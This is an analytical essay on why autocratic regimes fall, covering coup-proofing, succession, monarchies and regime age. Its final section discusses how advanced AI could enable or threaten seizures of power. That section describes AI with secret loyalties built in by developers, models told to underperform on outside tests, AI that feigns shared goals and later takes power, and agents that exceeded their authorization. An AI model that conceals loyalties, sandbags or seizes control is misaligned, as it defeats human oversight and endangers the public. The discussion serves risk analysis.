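An army organized to prevent coups fights badly. Caitlin Talmadge argues in *The Dictator's Army* (2015) that rulers who fear their officers promote for loyalty over skill, restrict training and discourage commanders from communicating with each other. These controls make it harder for units to coordinate a coup, but also harder for them to coordinate an attack. Talmadge's evidence includes Iraq's war with Iran, in which Iraqi units fought better after Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these controls.

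A weak army matters less to a ruler who faces no war, but in the Sahel insurgents are the main threat, and coup-proofing can lead to the coups it was meant to prevent. Niger's guard kept the best equipment while attacks reached the capital and its airport. Ben Hammou describes a loop in which juntas centralize power and fail to improve security, and the soldiers who bear the losses turn against them. Tchiani replaced his chief of staff on September 11, but replacing a few generals does little for such soldiers, who complain that they lack ammunition and reinforcements.

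Coup-proofing can also make civil war more likely. Philip Roessler's *The Enemy Within* (2011) argues that African rulers who shut rival ethnic groups out of government lower the risk of a coup but raise the risk of rebellion. Excluded leaders lose access to the capital's troops but keep their followers in their home regions. This may benefit the ruler, because a rebellion in a distant province is less likely than a coup to remove him, but it is usually much worse for the country.

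Rival forces can be dangerous for both reasons. In Sudan, Omar al-Bashir built up a paramilitary group, the Rapid Support Forces, partly as protection against his own army. In April 2019 it joined the generals who removed him. Four years later it attacked the army in what Powell and Thyne classify as an attempted coup. A civil war followed, and the group was strong enough that neither side could win quickly.

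### What the counts leave out

A count of coup attempts omits every plot that ended before anyone acted. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, a data set at the University of Illinois, includes some of them. From 1945 to early 2026 it lists 472 realized coups, 408 attempts and 281 conspiracies. It has many more attempts and successes than Powell and Thyne's data set, partly because it covers more years and partly because its compilers reviewed events that Powell and Thyne had rejected and added 66 of them.

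Even a list of conspiracies includes only those that a government discovered and announced. A government can keep a real plot secret to avoid looking weak, or invent one to justify a purge. Unrecorded failures would make coups look more successful than they are. If there were one for every recorded failure, the worldwide success rate would be 33 percent instead of the recorded 50 percent.

Coup counts are also a poor measure of deterrence. As with mass protest, quiet years are weak evidence of safety, because a country with no coup attempt in 50 years may have a loyal army or one watched so closely that nobody dares to discuss a coup.

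Some removals by insiders don't count as coups. In 1964 Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues conspired to vote him out of the Soviet leadership. They acted through the party's own committees, so his removal wasn't the open and illegal seizure that the definition requires. Coup counts may therefore make party regimes look safer for their leaders than they are, because insiders in these regimes can remove a leader legally.

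Leaders also break the rules to stay in power. Zhu defines an autocoup as a leader's refusal to hand over power as the rules require, and counts 110 attempts between 1945 and 2024. Of these, 87 (79 percent) succeeded, compared with about half of coup attempts. Leaders who extended their rule this way also tended to last longer than leaders who took power in a coup, although they had already shown that they could hold office.

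Guinea-Bissau may belong in either category. President Umaro Sissoco Embaló himself announced the coup against him in November 2025. The opposition and many observers suspected that he had staged it to avoid losing an election, but he denies staging it. According to PressAfrik's *Guinée-Bissau*, he announced in October 2026 that he would return and run for president. The authorities replied that conditions were not safe enough, and began removing his allies from the army and the government.

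## How do some regimes outlive their founders by generations?

Even a ruler who prevents every coup will die, and the regime then has to find a replacement. *When Dictators Die* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2016) studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012, and found that death rarely brought the regime down. Their summary for Good Authority, *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), compares these deaths with the other ways autocrats left office, such as coups, revolts and term limits.

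| | Ruler died in office | Ruler left another way |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87% | 43% |
| Regime intact five years later | 76% | 32% |
| Coup in the year of exit | 6% | 32% |
| Ruler's average time in office | 16 years | 7 years |

About ten of the 79 regimes had ended by the following year, and new autocracies replaced seven of those ten. A similar review of 79 deaths, published on the website Madan, found that 92 percent of the regimes survived. The two counts differ by four regimes, possibly because the researchers coded a few doubtful cases differently.

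In a university press release, *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), Kendall-Taylor and Frantz attribute the calm after a dictator's natural death to the insiders left behind. They argue that a ruler who lasts that long must have kept most insiders loyal. Those insiders want to keep their privileges, and the surest way is to agree quickly on a successor.

Comparing natural death with other exits makes it look safer than it is, because a revolt that drives out the ruler and his party is itself the end of the regime. A better benchmark is the average failure rate of 5 percent a year, at which about 77 percent of regimes would survive any five years. That is almost the same as the share that survived five years after a ruler's death. But the risk after a death was concentrated at the start, with about 13 percent of regimes falling by the following year and the rest then failing at a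 little over 3 percent a year. Regimes whose rulers lasted 16 years were probably already safer than average, so the death may have raised their risk by more than this benchmark suggests.

Sudden deaths have different effects. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) compared successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders between 1875 and 2004. Whether an attempt succeeds is largely luck, so the two groups of leaders should be alike in other ways. When assassins killed an autocrat, the country on average made a sustained move toward democracy. Perhaps insiders can prepare for a death from old age or illness but not for a murder. Jones and Olken's design is also stronger than that of Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, who had no comparable group of rulers who nearly died and recovered.

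### Founders and their parties

Studies of rulers who die naturally in office leave out many weak regimes, because those regimes often lose their rulers first. In 2016 an article by Madan in Good Authority warned that Zimbabwe could become unstable if Robert Mugabe, then 92, died in office. The army removed him the next year. The article also named three other aging rulers who had not identified an heir: Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, Omar al-Bashir of Sudan and Paul Biya of Cameroon. Bouteflika and Bashir fell amid mass protests in 2019, while Biya won another term in October 2025, at 92.

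This helps explain a finding that seems to contradict the one on deaths. *Ruling Parties in Authoritarian Regimes* (Meng 2019) found that most ruling parties in dictatorships worldwide between 1946 and 2008 did not survive the death or departure of their founding leader. These included many that other researchers had coded as leading single-party regimes.

Meng counts parties, while Kendall-Taylor and Frantz count regimes, which can continue under a different party or none. Meng also looks only at founders, while the other study includes the deaths of later leaders such as Leonid Brezhnev, who died in 1982 after the Soviet party had already replaced its leader several times. A founder can also leave through a coup, like the one that ended Kwame Nkrumah's party in Ghana.

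Most parties fail to outlive their founders, even though three-quarters survive a founder's natural death. Both findings can be true because parties survive less often when the founder leaves in other ways. Suppose that 20 of 100 founders die in office, the other 80 leave in other ways, and their parties survive at the five-year rates in the table. Then 15 parties outlive a founder who died and 26 outlive one who left, so 59 of the 100 disappear.

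A regime is much more likely to survive its ruler's death when the ruler holds less power personally. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz report that 22 percent of highly personalized dictatorships, those without a strong party or military, collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 percent of institutionalized ones. If a ruler dies every 16 years, a regime goes through about six deaths in a century. At those rates, an institutionalized regime would have a 69 percent chance of surviving all six, and a highly personalized one a 23 percent chance. These estimates leave out coups and revolts between deaths.

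A leader's long rule does little to prepare a regime to survive that leader's departure. *After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz 2022) examined non-monarchical rulers who had held power for at least 20 years and were in office at some point between 1992 and 2019. Death was the most common cause of exit, at 31 percent, followed by revolts at 24 percent and coups at 10 percent. A year after the exit, the same regime was still in power in only 45 percent of cases. A new autocracy had replaced it in 31 percent and a democracy in 24 percent. Such rulers often stay in power by sidelining the competent officials and weakening the institutions that a successor would need.

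A regime can also outlive its founder while abandoning his aims. Mao Zedong died in 1976, and within a few years the Chinese Communist Party was dismantling his collective farms. Keeping a regime in power is therefore a lesser achievement than preserving its founder's aims, which some people expect machines could one day do.

### The trouble with naming an heir

Autocrats have good reasons to put off choosing a successor, but waiting is also dangerous. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) describes both risks. If there is no heir, insiders expect a struggle when the ruler dies and have little reason to stay loyal to an old man who soon won't be able to reward them. Some may strike early to get ahead of their rivals, which is known as the coordination problem. If there is an heir, he gains followers and stands to take over when the ruler is gone, so he has the means and motive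 to get rid of the ruler sooner. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem.

An heir's age affects how dangerous he is to the ruler. Suppose a ruler is 60, his son is 35, and his brother is 58. Everyone in the family lives to 75, and a coup by either the son or the brother would have an even chance of success.

| Heir | Years in power if he waits | Years in power if a coup succeeds now | Expected years from attempting a coup |
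|---|---|---|---|
| Son, 35 | 25 | 40 | 20 |
| Brother, 58 | 2 | 17 | 8.5 |

The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that inheritance by the eldest son solves two problems: uncertainty among insiders about who will rule next, and the heir's temptation to seize power early. A son is usually young enough to outlive the ruler, so he does better by waiting. A brother is closer to the ruler's age and may never inherit unless he takes power by force.

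Most modern autocrats have no such heir and choose a colleague, or nobody. Saddam Hussein was Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr's deputy and then forced him out. In Kazakhstan, Nursultan Nazarbayev stepped down as president in 2019 after 29 years, handed the office to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev and kept control as chair of the Security Council. Observers thought Vladimir Putin might copy the arrangement, but during mass protests in January 2022 Tokayev took over as chair of the council and had Nazarbayev's allies arrested.

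Choosing a relative as successor can offend everyone else. Many observers think Hosni Mubarak's plan for his son Gamal to succeed him caused unrest in Egypt's elite before the 2011 uprising.

The danger from an heir probably changes over time. *Last step to the throne* models the relationship between a ruler and his heir and finds that conflict is most likely midway through it. The ruler tolerates the heir less as the heir gains power, but a ruler close to death has less reason to replace him. In the model, a fixed order of succession can make conflict more likely, because the ruler can no longer replace an heir he has come to fear.

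North Korea's rulers have handed power from father to son twice. Goldring and Ward (2025) argue in *Authoritarian Survival and Leadership Succession in North Korea and Beyond* that a personalist ruler helps the heir build a following among people outside the ruler's inner circle. Once in office, the heir governs with them while pushing aside his father's associates, and later purges some of his own backers. Kim Jong Un took over in December 2011 and had his uncle Jang Song Thaek, one of his father's most senior officials, executed two years later.

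President Islam Karimov of Uzbekistan died in September 2016 without a public heir. Under the constitution, power should have passed to the chairman of the Senate, but insiders gave it to the prime minister, Shavkat Mirziyoyev, and the regime went on as before. Powerful insiders who already know each other well can evidently solve the coordination problem in a few days.

### Eight centuries of kings

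European monarchies offer a much longer test, because they used different succession rules and made them public. OUPblog's *The perennial problem of succession* (2022) describes how a monarch's death set off civil wars and wars between states, and how the danger lasted until someone secured the throne.

Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and compared three succession rules. Under primogeniture, the eldest son inherits. Under election, an elite chooses the monarch, usually from the royal family. Under agnatic seniority, the throne passes to the ruler's eldest brother first. They counted monarchs as deposed if domestic enemies murdered them, forced them to abdicate or killed them in a civil war. The last column is the share deposed divided by the average reign.

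| Rule | Monarchs | Deposed | Average reign | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 years | 0.7 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 years | 4.0 |
| Agnatic seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 years | 6.3 |

Kokkonen and Sundell found that the risk of deposition was 63 percent lower under primogeniture than under election, after adjusting for religion, parliaments, foreign threats and the age of the state, which might also have affected the risk. When they compared each state only with itself before and after a change of succession rule, the risk was still 66 percent lower. Only 12 states changed their rule, so this stricter test rests on few cases.

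The evidence that parliaments protected monarchs is weaker. Monarchs in states with a parliament faced about half the risk of deposition in the first comparison, but that difference disappeared in the comparison within states.

Kings may also have adopted primogeniture because they were already strong enough to impose it. Kokkonen and Sundell counted a succession law only if at least one succession had followed it and the new monarch had lasted a year. This excludes laws that failed immediately, which probably makes succession laws look somewhat safer than they were.

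The evidence for Tullock's explanation is weaker than the evidence for the rule. Monarchs whose brothers succeeded them were about four times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs whose sons did. But as Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge, the deposition may explain who the successor was, because anyone who overthrows a king is unlikely to let the king's son inherit. In a later study of 27 monarchies, Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues (2021) found that relatives in general protected monarchs from other elites, and that female relatives also reduced the risk of deposition by the family itself.

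A drawback of primogeniture was that it put children and incompetents on the throne. States that used it were at first more likely to lose a monarch to foreign enemies, and it became an advantage only after two or three centuries. Broadstreet's *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death* notes that election and inheritance by brothers produced adult rulers who were readier for battle.

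States that used primogeniture were more stable, and more of them survived in the long run. Of the 19 that used it throughout, ten survived to 1800, most of the others joined a neighbor through a dynastic union, and only one, Mallorca, was conquered. None of the 11 states that never adopted it survived to 1800, and foreign enemies conquered nine of them.

Few modern autocrats can use hereditary succession. *Anne Meng presented her paper*, an abstract from the New Economic School in Moscow, reports that it was extremely rare in dictatorships between 1946 and 2015. When it happens, it may extend a regime by only one generation. Bashar al-Assad inherited Syria in 2000 and lost it in 2024. Ali Bongo succeeded his father in Gabon in 2009, and his own guards overthrew him in 2023.

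### Written rules

Almost every modern autocracy has institutions that could in principle manage a succession. Meng's *Constraining Dictatorship* reports that between 1946 and 2008, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 percent of the time and a legislature 85 percent of the time, and 93 percent of autocracies had a constitution. Yet 44 percent of leadership transitions in that period were not peaceful. Meng argues that institutions restrain a leader only if they give power to someone else, such as a vice president with a staff, a budget and a following.

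Guinea and Tanzania both began independence as single-party states with a founding president, a legislature that met regularly and elections on schedule, but only Tanzania's regime outlived its founder. In Guinea, Ahmed Sékou Touré left the posts of prime minister and defense minister vacant for more than half his time in office, and the constitution had no clear rule of succession. When he died in 1984, the army seized power before his colleagues could settle on a successor. It disbanded the party, dissolved the assembly and abolished the constitution. The coup's leader, Lansana Conté, ruled until he died in December 2008, and soldiers took over again within hours.

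Tanzania's constitution limits presidents to two terms and makes the vice president the successor if the president dies. Julius Nyerere, the founding president, retired in 1985, and his party is still in power. When President John Magufuli died in March 2021, Vice President Samia Suluhu Hassan took over without a power struggle. In October 2025 the authorities declared her the winner of an election with about 98 percent of the vote. They had kept the main opposition candidates off the ballot, and security forces shot at protesters. The succession rule had preserved the regime, but it is hard to believe that anywhere near 98 percent of the public accepted it.

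Two countries are too few to show that the succession rule made the difference. Meng (2021), in *Winning the Game of Thrones*, compared a wider set of African autocracies and found that those whose constitutions made the vice president the successor were more likely to have peaceful transitions. Meng argues that a vice president's resources deter other factions from contesting the succession, while an heir without a power base is easy to push aside. *Countering Coups* also finds that succession rules protect rulers from coup attempts, because ambitious insiders have more to gain by waiting.

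This seems to conflict with the crown-prince problem, since a powerful vice president is the kind of heir a ruler should fear. Both can be true if a succession rule makes the heir more dangerous but everyone else less dangerous. The African evidence suggests that the second effect is usually larger, though rulers without serious rivals may be the ones who feel safe enough to write such a rule.

Two successions in 2026 tested these ideas under foreign attack. Iran's Assembly of Experts replaced Ali Khamenei with his son, although it is uncertain how much the son controls. In Venezuela, American forces captured President Nicolás Maduro in January, and his vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president within days. In both countries, a formal procedure quickly produced a successor after a shock that insiders had not planned. Both cases are too recent to show much about whether such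 successions can keep a regime in power for five years, let alone a generation.

### Do regimes grow safer with age?

The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1968 that as long as an organization's first leaders are still in charge, nobody can be sure it will last, and that each peaceful succession makes it more firmly established. If he is right, the risk of breakdown should fall as a regime ages.

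The clearest modern evidence is Svolik's finding that established dictators have less to fear from insiders. But this makes only the leader more secure, and the regime may depend on him so much that it fails when he goes.

Old regimes can also look safer because fragile ones tend to fail early. Suppose half of all regimes have a 94 percent chance of surviving each ruler's death and the other half have a 78 percent chance. On average, 86 percent survive the first death. Among those that survive five, 72 percent belong to the safer half, and the average chance of surviving a sixth is 89 percent. Surviving five successions is therefore only mild evidence that a regime will survive the next, unless each success also strengthens its institutions, as Huntington thought.

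Some ruling parties weaken as they age. *Who's Dominant?*, a study of multiparty regimes between 1950 and 2006, finds that most dominant parties once had a monopoly on power, and it recommends studying how fast this early advantage decays. It also warns against comparing only the longest-lived parties, since any explanation must also account for those that lost their advantage early.

Over longer periods, a state's risk of ending seems to rise. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Marten Scheffer and his coauthors applied survival analysis to hundreds of premodern states and found that this risk climbed steeply for about the first two centuries, then leveled off. They suggest possible causes including environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality and institutions that let elites extract wealth from everyone else.

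Gaps in the historical record could explain part of this pattern. A state that lasted five years left few documents, and historians may never have counted it, which would make the early risk look lower than it was. A premodern state is also a different unit from a modern regime, because several dynasties could rule the same state in turn. Still, the data from Geddes and colleagues can't contradict the pattern, because a danger that builds over two centuries would barely show up in 65 years.

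### Three regimes that lasted

The Tokugawa shogunate, the Soviet Union and Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) all outlived their founders by more than half a century.

| Regime | Years in power | How leaders changed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokugawa Japan | 1603–1868 | Inheritance within one family, with branch houses in reserve | Regional lords allied against it after foreign powers forced the country open |
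| Soviet Union | 1917–1991 | No fixed rule; senior party officials chose and sometimes removed leaders | Reforms from the top, then the secession of its republics |
| Mexico under the PRI | 1929–2000 | One six-year term each, with a successor picked by the president | Splits in the party, then defeat in elections |

Tokugawa Ieyasu came to power because his predecessor's succession failed. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had unified Japan, died in 1598 and left a five-year-old heir in the care of a council that included Ieyasu. Ieyasu defeated his rivals two years later and became shogun in 1603. He passed the title to his adult son in 1605 but kept directing affairs until his death in 1616, so his son had 11 years in office before he had to govern alone. Djuve and colleagues date the regime from 1615, when Ieyasu destroyed the last of the Toyotomi.

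Tokugawa Ieyasu's descendants kept branch families that could supply an heir when the main line died out, as it did in 1716. They also required regional lords to spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and to leave their families there. The lords of Satsuma and Chōshū, whom the Tokugawa had shut out of national government for more than two centuries, kept their own lands and soldiers. The two domains led the alliance that overthrew the shogunate after American warships arrived in 1853.

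The Soviet Union never had a standard way for its leaders to leave office. Two of its eight leaders, Georgy Malenkov and Nikita Khrushchev, lost power to insiders, while the two who served longest, Joseph Stalin and Leonid Brezhnev, died in office. But the party's top committees always remained to choose the next leader. Brezhnev died in November 1982 and his next two successors died within 28 months, yet the regime survived. Its leaders then followed the usual procedure to choose Mikhail Gorbachev, who was healthy and 54. His reforms weakened the party's control, and the country broke up in 1991. A regime can therefore manage succession and still fall because of what the successor does.

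Plutarco Elías Calles founded Mexico's ruling party in 1929, the year after his presidency ended, and tried to govern through the presidents who followed. In 1936 one of them, Lázaro Cárdenas, exiled him to the United States. From then on, presidents served one term, picked a successor and gave up power. An ambitious politician who missed one chance could hope for another in six years, and the president's favorite had little reason to plot because he would soon have the job anyway.

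That arrangement depended on the losers staying in the party. In 1987 Cárdenas's son Cuauhtémoc, unhappy with the party's economic policies and how it chose its candidate, left with a group of allies. He ran for president in 1988 and lost in a count that many Mexicans considered fraudulent. The party lost its majority in the lower house in 1997 and the presidency in 2000.

In all three countries the ruling group could replace a leader without a civil war, and for most of the regime's life ambitious people had little chance of a career outside it. None of the three regimes fell simply because a ruler died. Opponents with their own resources brought down the first, a leader's reforms undid the second, and voters removed the third after some of its own politicians gave them an alternative.

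## Which causes of regime failure would still threaten a body that controls advanced AI?

Apart from foreign attack, nearly every danger that has ended a coercive regime came from people the regime needed. Soldiers refused to shoot, officials plotted, heirs grew impatient and workers went on strike. If machines could do these people's jobs, whoever controlled the machines might escape some of these dangers.

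Even dictators now rely on troops, civil servants and a workforce, which spreads power through society. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI systems loyal to one person could let a ruler do without those people, and eventually without close allies too. The AI they consider would surpass the best human experts at weapons development, planning, persuasion and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers.

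Totalitarian regimes, which try to make the whole population subservient to the state, have ended through defeat in war, resistance at home, or a change of course after a leader died or stepped down. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argues that advanced AI could weaken all three forces, so that such a regime might last for centuries or longer.

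Both arguments are conditional. Forethought acknowledges that the AI it describes is far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. AI has improved quickly since then, but people still staff armies and ministries. How much of the historical record would still apply depends on which people each danger involved.

| Cause of failure | Whom the ruler depended on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agents refuse orders | Soldiers and police who carry out repression | Tunisia, 2011 |
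| Insiders defect | Allies with their own followers, money or skills | Kenya, 2002 |
| Coup | Officers with troops, and the other officers who choose a side | Ghana, 1966 |
| Failed succession | An heir, and insiders willing to accept one | Guinea, 1984 |
| Popular revolt | Workers, and soldiers who have to face the crowd | East Germany, 1989 |
| Outside powers | Foreign enemies who hold back, or a foreign patron | Cambodia's Khmer Rouge, 1979 |

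### Agents who refuse orders

Advanced AI would most change the danger that a regime's own forces will not defend it. Tunisia's soldiers had little reason to save Ben Ali, and the Stasi's local offices ignored an order for mass arrests in Leipzig, perhaps because they expected to be held responsible for the arrests later. A machine has no relatives in the crowd and no career to protect under the next government. 80,000 Hours notes that military leaders have sometimes resisted orders they thought unjust, and that autonomous weapons would undermine such resistance.

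But whether a machine refuses depends partly on what its designers tell it to do. Forethought wants military AI to make its own judgments and sometimes to refuse an order even when a leader insists that the order is legal. It also describes a scenario in which this safeguard fails. Tension with a rival power pushes a government to buy robot soldiers quickly, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. In some circumstances, the robots then follow illegal orders. Refusal could survive automation, but only if someone builds it in and the ruler can't remove it.

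Machines may also disobey in ways that nobody intended. In 2026, AI developers reported incidents in which their agents did more than they were authorized to do. These incidents show that an AI system can overstep its instructions, but they don't show that it would try to take power.

Forethought considers a worse possibility, in which someone seizes power with AI systems that only pretend to share the ruler's goals, and the systems later take power themselves. By relying on AI, the ruler would have avoided the risk that human agents refuse orders but taken on the risk that the AI systems rebel. Nobody knows how likely this is, because it depends on whether developers learn to give AI the goals they intend and to check that they have succeeded.

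Even without any such plan, identical machines could fail together. Suppose a ruler has 100 units of soldiers, and each unit has a 10 percent chance of refusing an order. If the units decide independently, about ten refuse, and the chance that more than half do is practically zero. If all 100 run the same AI system, and it has a 10 percent chance of refusing, the average number of refusals is still ten, but there is a 10 percent chance that every unit refuses and the ruler has no army.

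The contrast is less sharp in practice because human refusals also spread, as officers watch each other and guess who will win. Using several different AI systems would make a total failure less likely, but the ruler would then have to manage several suppliers, each of which could become a rival.

### The people who run the machines

A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with AI would still need people to train the systems, hold the access codes, approve updates and keep the data centers running. These people would form a new and probably much smaller ruling coalition. Their loyalty would matter because, as Svolik argued, no court can enforce a bargain between a ruler and the people who help him stay in power.

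In selectorate theory, a ruler pays less for supporters' loyalty when they are easier to replace. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units to spend on rewards and needs five administrators, but only ten people have the skills for the job. A rival with the same budget would have to choose from the same ten, so an administrator who defected would have a one-in-two chance of receiving 200 units. That is worth 100 units on average, so the ruler must pay 500 to keep all five. If AI tools allowed any of 1,000 officials to do the job, defecting would be worth only one unit on average, and the ruler could keep all five for five units.

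The danger from the new inner circle therefore depends on whether its members are replaceable. Forethought expects that the leaders of an AI project could eventually replace their human researchers with AI, leaving only a few executives with access to the best systems. A person who could supervise those systems alone would have no inner circle to fear, but would also have nobody to notice a mistake or keep the systems running during an illness.

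AI could also help a ruler watch the remaining insiders. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites research showing that China's government often leaves posts about local corruption uncensored to monitor local officials. Better monitoring would make it harder for administrators to plot.

But concealment would also become easier, which could help either side. In Svolik's model, a ruler can gain power at the allies' expense if the allies don't notice in time. Forethought warns that leaders of an AI project might hide how capable their systems are, even by instructing a model to do badly on outside tests. It also warns of secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve an institution but works for someone else. A chief executive could have one generation of AI build the same loyalty into the next, and outsiders might never detect it. The ruler's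 administrators could also try to build secret loyalties into the AI systems the ruler relies on.

Insiders might also have more to fight over. In the earlier example of Svolik's bargain, the ruler and allies divided 100 units of spoils. After the ruler had taken 10 extra units, the allies' share was 40, and a coup had a 70 percent chance of winning them 60. Suppose a failed coup also brings a penalty, such as prison, equal to 20 units however large the prize is.

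| Spoils to divide | Allies' share if they accept | Expected value of a coup to the allies |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 42 − 6 = 36 |
| 1,000 | 400 | 420 − 6 = 414 |

The allies accept the ruler's grab when the prize is small but rebel when it is ten times larger, because the penalty is then small by comparison. This result would be weaker if further gains mattered less to people who were already rich, or if the ruler could raise the penalty. It would be stronger if control of advanced AI looked permanent. Mexican politicians who missed the presidency could hope for another chance in six years, whereas insiders who expected the winner to rule forever would have only one chance to act. The danger may therefore be greatest just before the ruler's control is complete.

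Some decisions about who gets access to powerful AI already rest with a few people. In 2026 Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because the model could find and exploit software flaws, and gave selected companies access so that they could repair their systems first. The choice was cautious, but a private company made it using its own criteria. An insider who could overrule or leak such a decision would have a good deal of bargaining power.

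### Coups

Coups had become a less common way for autocracies to fall even before advanced AI. Frantz and her coauthors report that coups ended about a third of the 198 autocratic regimes that fell between 1946 and 2000, but only about 9 percent of those that fell between 2001 and 2017. The share that fell to protests rose from 16 to 23 percent.

A typical coup succeeds because officers join the side they expect to win. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 interview on the AI-risk podcast AXRP, Davidson applies Singh's account of this to machines. He argues that a plotter might need the secret loyalty of only 10 percent of a country's forces if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Designers might program machines to stand aside so that they don't take sides. That rule would prevent some abuses, but it would also let whoever controlled the 10 percent act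 without opposition from the rest.

Forethought describes four ways to seize power with military AI. Its aim is to warn governments, but a ruler who already held power through machines could lose it in the same ways:

- The command structure may give too much authority to one person, such as a defense minister who can order every system to act.
- A developer may have built a secret loyalty into the systems.
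- Someone with much better hacking ability may disable some systems and take over others.
- Someone may secretly build a new robot army.

An attacker using any of the first three routes would not have to persuade soldiers, and so would have no reason to seize a television station. The plotters would also be harder to find, because a conspiracy of officers can leak whenever it approaches a new recruit, while a single engineer would not have to tell anyone. However, the engineer would need rare access and skill, whereas almost any officer with a few hundred troops could attempt a traditional coup.

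Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several providers and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup. This resembles counterbalancing, in which a ruler sets up rival armed forces. Counterbalancing helps a ruler defeat coups but may provoke one while the rival force is new. Machines would not resent a rival unit's better equipment, so that risk might disappear, but the generals and companies that lost influence could still resent the arrangement.

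Some of the military weakness that coup-proofing causes may also remain when machines replace soldiers. A machine army that needed three separate people to approve each order would be harder to steal but slower to respond to an attack. A ruler could limit the delay by requiring the three approvals only for the most dangerous orders, but someone would have to decide in advance which orders those were.

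### Succession

80,000 Hours argues that AI could solve the succession problem because AI systems can outlast dictators and don't have to change over time. A dictator could give a system control of the army, the police and cyber defenses, and tell it to keep pursuing certain goals after the dictator's death. The system could keep many copies of itself, correct errors in its code and move to new hardware when the old wore out.

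If an AI system could be made never to revise its goals, it would remove a danger that even stable regimes have faced. It would not produce a reformer like Gorbachev, or a guardian like Tokugawa Ieyasu, who pushed aside the heir he was supposed to protect.

The advantage applies only if the ruler hands control to the system. A ruler who leaves the machines to a human heir still has the crown-prince problem, perhaps in a worse form. Kim Jong Un spent his first years in power pushing aside his father's associates, but an heir who inherited the access codes to an obedient army could take control in a day. A nervous ruler would therefore have more reason to withhold the codes. If the ruler then died suddenly, there might be nobody who could use the machines, or several people might race to break into them.

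A body that rules as a committee would still have to choose new members, but it would also keep an advantage, since institutionalized dictatorships survive a leader's death more often than highly personalized ones. Using AI to concentrate power in one person would therefore make the regime more dependent on that person, unless the AI could fully take their place.

An unchanging system could still fail because it cannot adapt. Mao's successors kept the Chinese Communist Party in power partly by abandoning his economic policies, and a system loyal to Mao's instructions would have had to stop them. A very capable system might interpret its instructions sensibly as the world changed, but the more freely it could interpret them, the less certain the founder could be that it would preserve what the founder cared about.

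Longer lives would also help rulers less than they might hope. 80,000 Hours notes that Nazarbayev spent millions of public dollars on life-extension research, which reportedly produced only a yogurt drink. He was still alive when his chosen successor took over his last important post and had Nazarbayev's allies arrested.

### Popular revolt

Mass protest threatens a regime because it can force soldiers to choose a side and can stop the economy. Obedient machines in place of soldiers would remove that choice. Forethought argues that such machines could also make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, because a ruler could replace the strikers with AI workers.

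Davidson describes a military government in Ghana that returned power to civilians because discontent was so widespread that the country no longer functioned. The junta needed other people's cooperation, but a body that controls sufficiently powerful AI might not. To do without that cooperation, the body would need cheap robots as well as capable software. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1, but no robot can yet do everything that human workers do.

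AI could also stop protests before they start, by finding organizers early or by making people afraid to show what they think. There is already evidence from facial recognition in China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues matched 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with records of about three million government purchases. One contract was for a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

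Chinese police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in unrest (a typical difference between places and quarters) led to about 0.2 standard deviations more purchases in the next quarter. A simple comparison would therefore make AI look as if it caused unrest. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used weather conditions that make protest more likely on days when people elsewhere in China are protesting. They tested whether the same weather produced less unrest in places that already had more police AI.

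An increase of one standard deviation in police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on protests by about a quarter. A similar increase in both police AI and surveillance cameras cut the effect by about half. AI that schools, hospitals and public banks had bought made no clear difference, which suggests that the police systems mattered, not just having a modern local government.

The estimate is imprecise. In the simplest statistical model, the results are consistent with a reduction of anywhere from almost zero to about half. The police could not control the weather, but they could control the amount of AI, so places with more of it may have differed in other ways that Beraja and colleagues could not measure. The counts of unrest come from news reports and include demands and threats as well as street protests.

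The police hired fewer people in the year after buying the technology, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This partly fits Forethought's expectation that machines will replace the agents of repression, but people still had to read the results and make the arrests.

Frantz and her coauthors tested whether such tools keep regimes in power. Their index combines expert ratings of how far governments censor, monitor or shut down the internet and social media. The table shows what happened in autocracies between 2001 and 2017 when the index had been one unit higher the year before. One unit is slightly more than a standard deviation.

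| Outcome | Estimated difference | Usual level |
|---|---|---|
| At least one protest in a year | 4 to 6 points less likely | 58% |
| Amount of protest | 6 to 10% lower | — |
| Regime collapse, comparing different regimes | About 1.3 points less likely | 3.7% |
| Regime collapse, comparing each regime with itself over time | Close to zero | 3.7% |

Regimes with more digital repression were less likely to fall, but a regime that increased its digital repression did not become noticeably safer. The first result could mean that secure governments have more money and time to build these systems. It was also no longer statistically significant when Frantz and colleagues used other statistical methods. But only 41 regimes collapsed in the period, which is too few to rule out a modest benefit.

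In this study, governments that increased digital repression also used more torture and political killing, perhaps because they had better information about whom to target. The Stasi needed about one spy for every 66 East Germans. Digital tools let a government use fewer spies, but these governments still relied on people for the violence.

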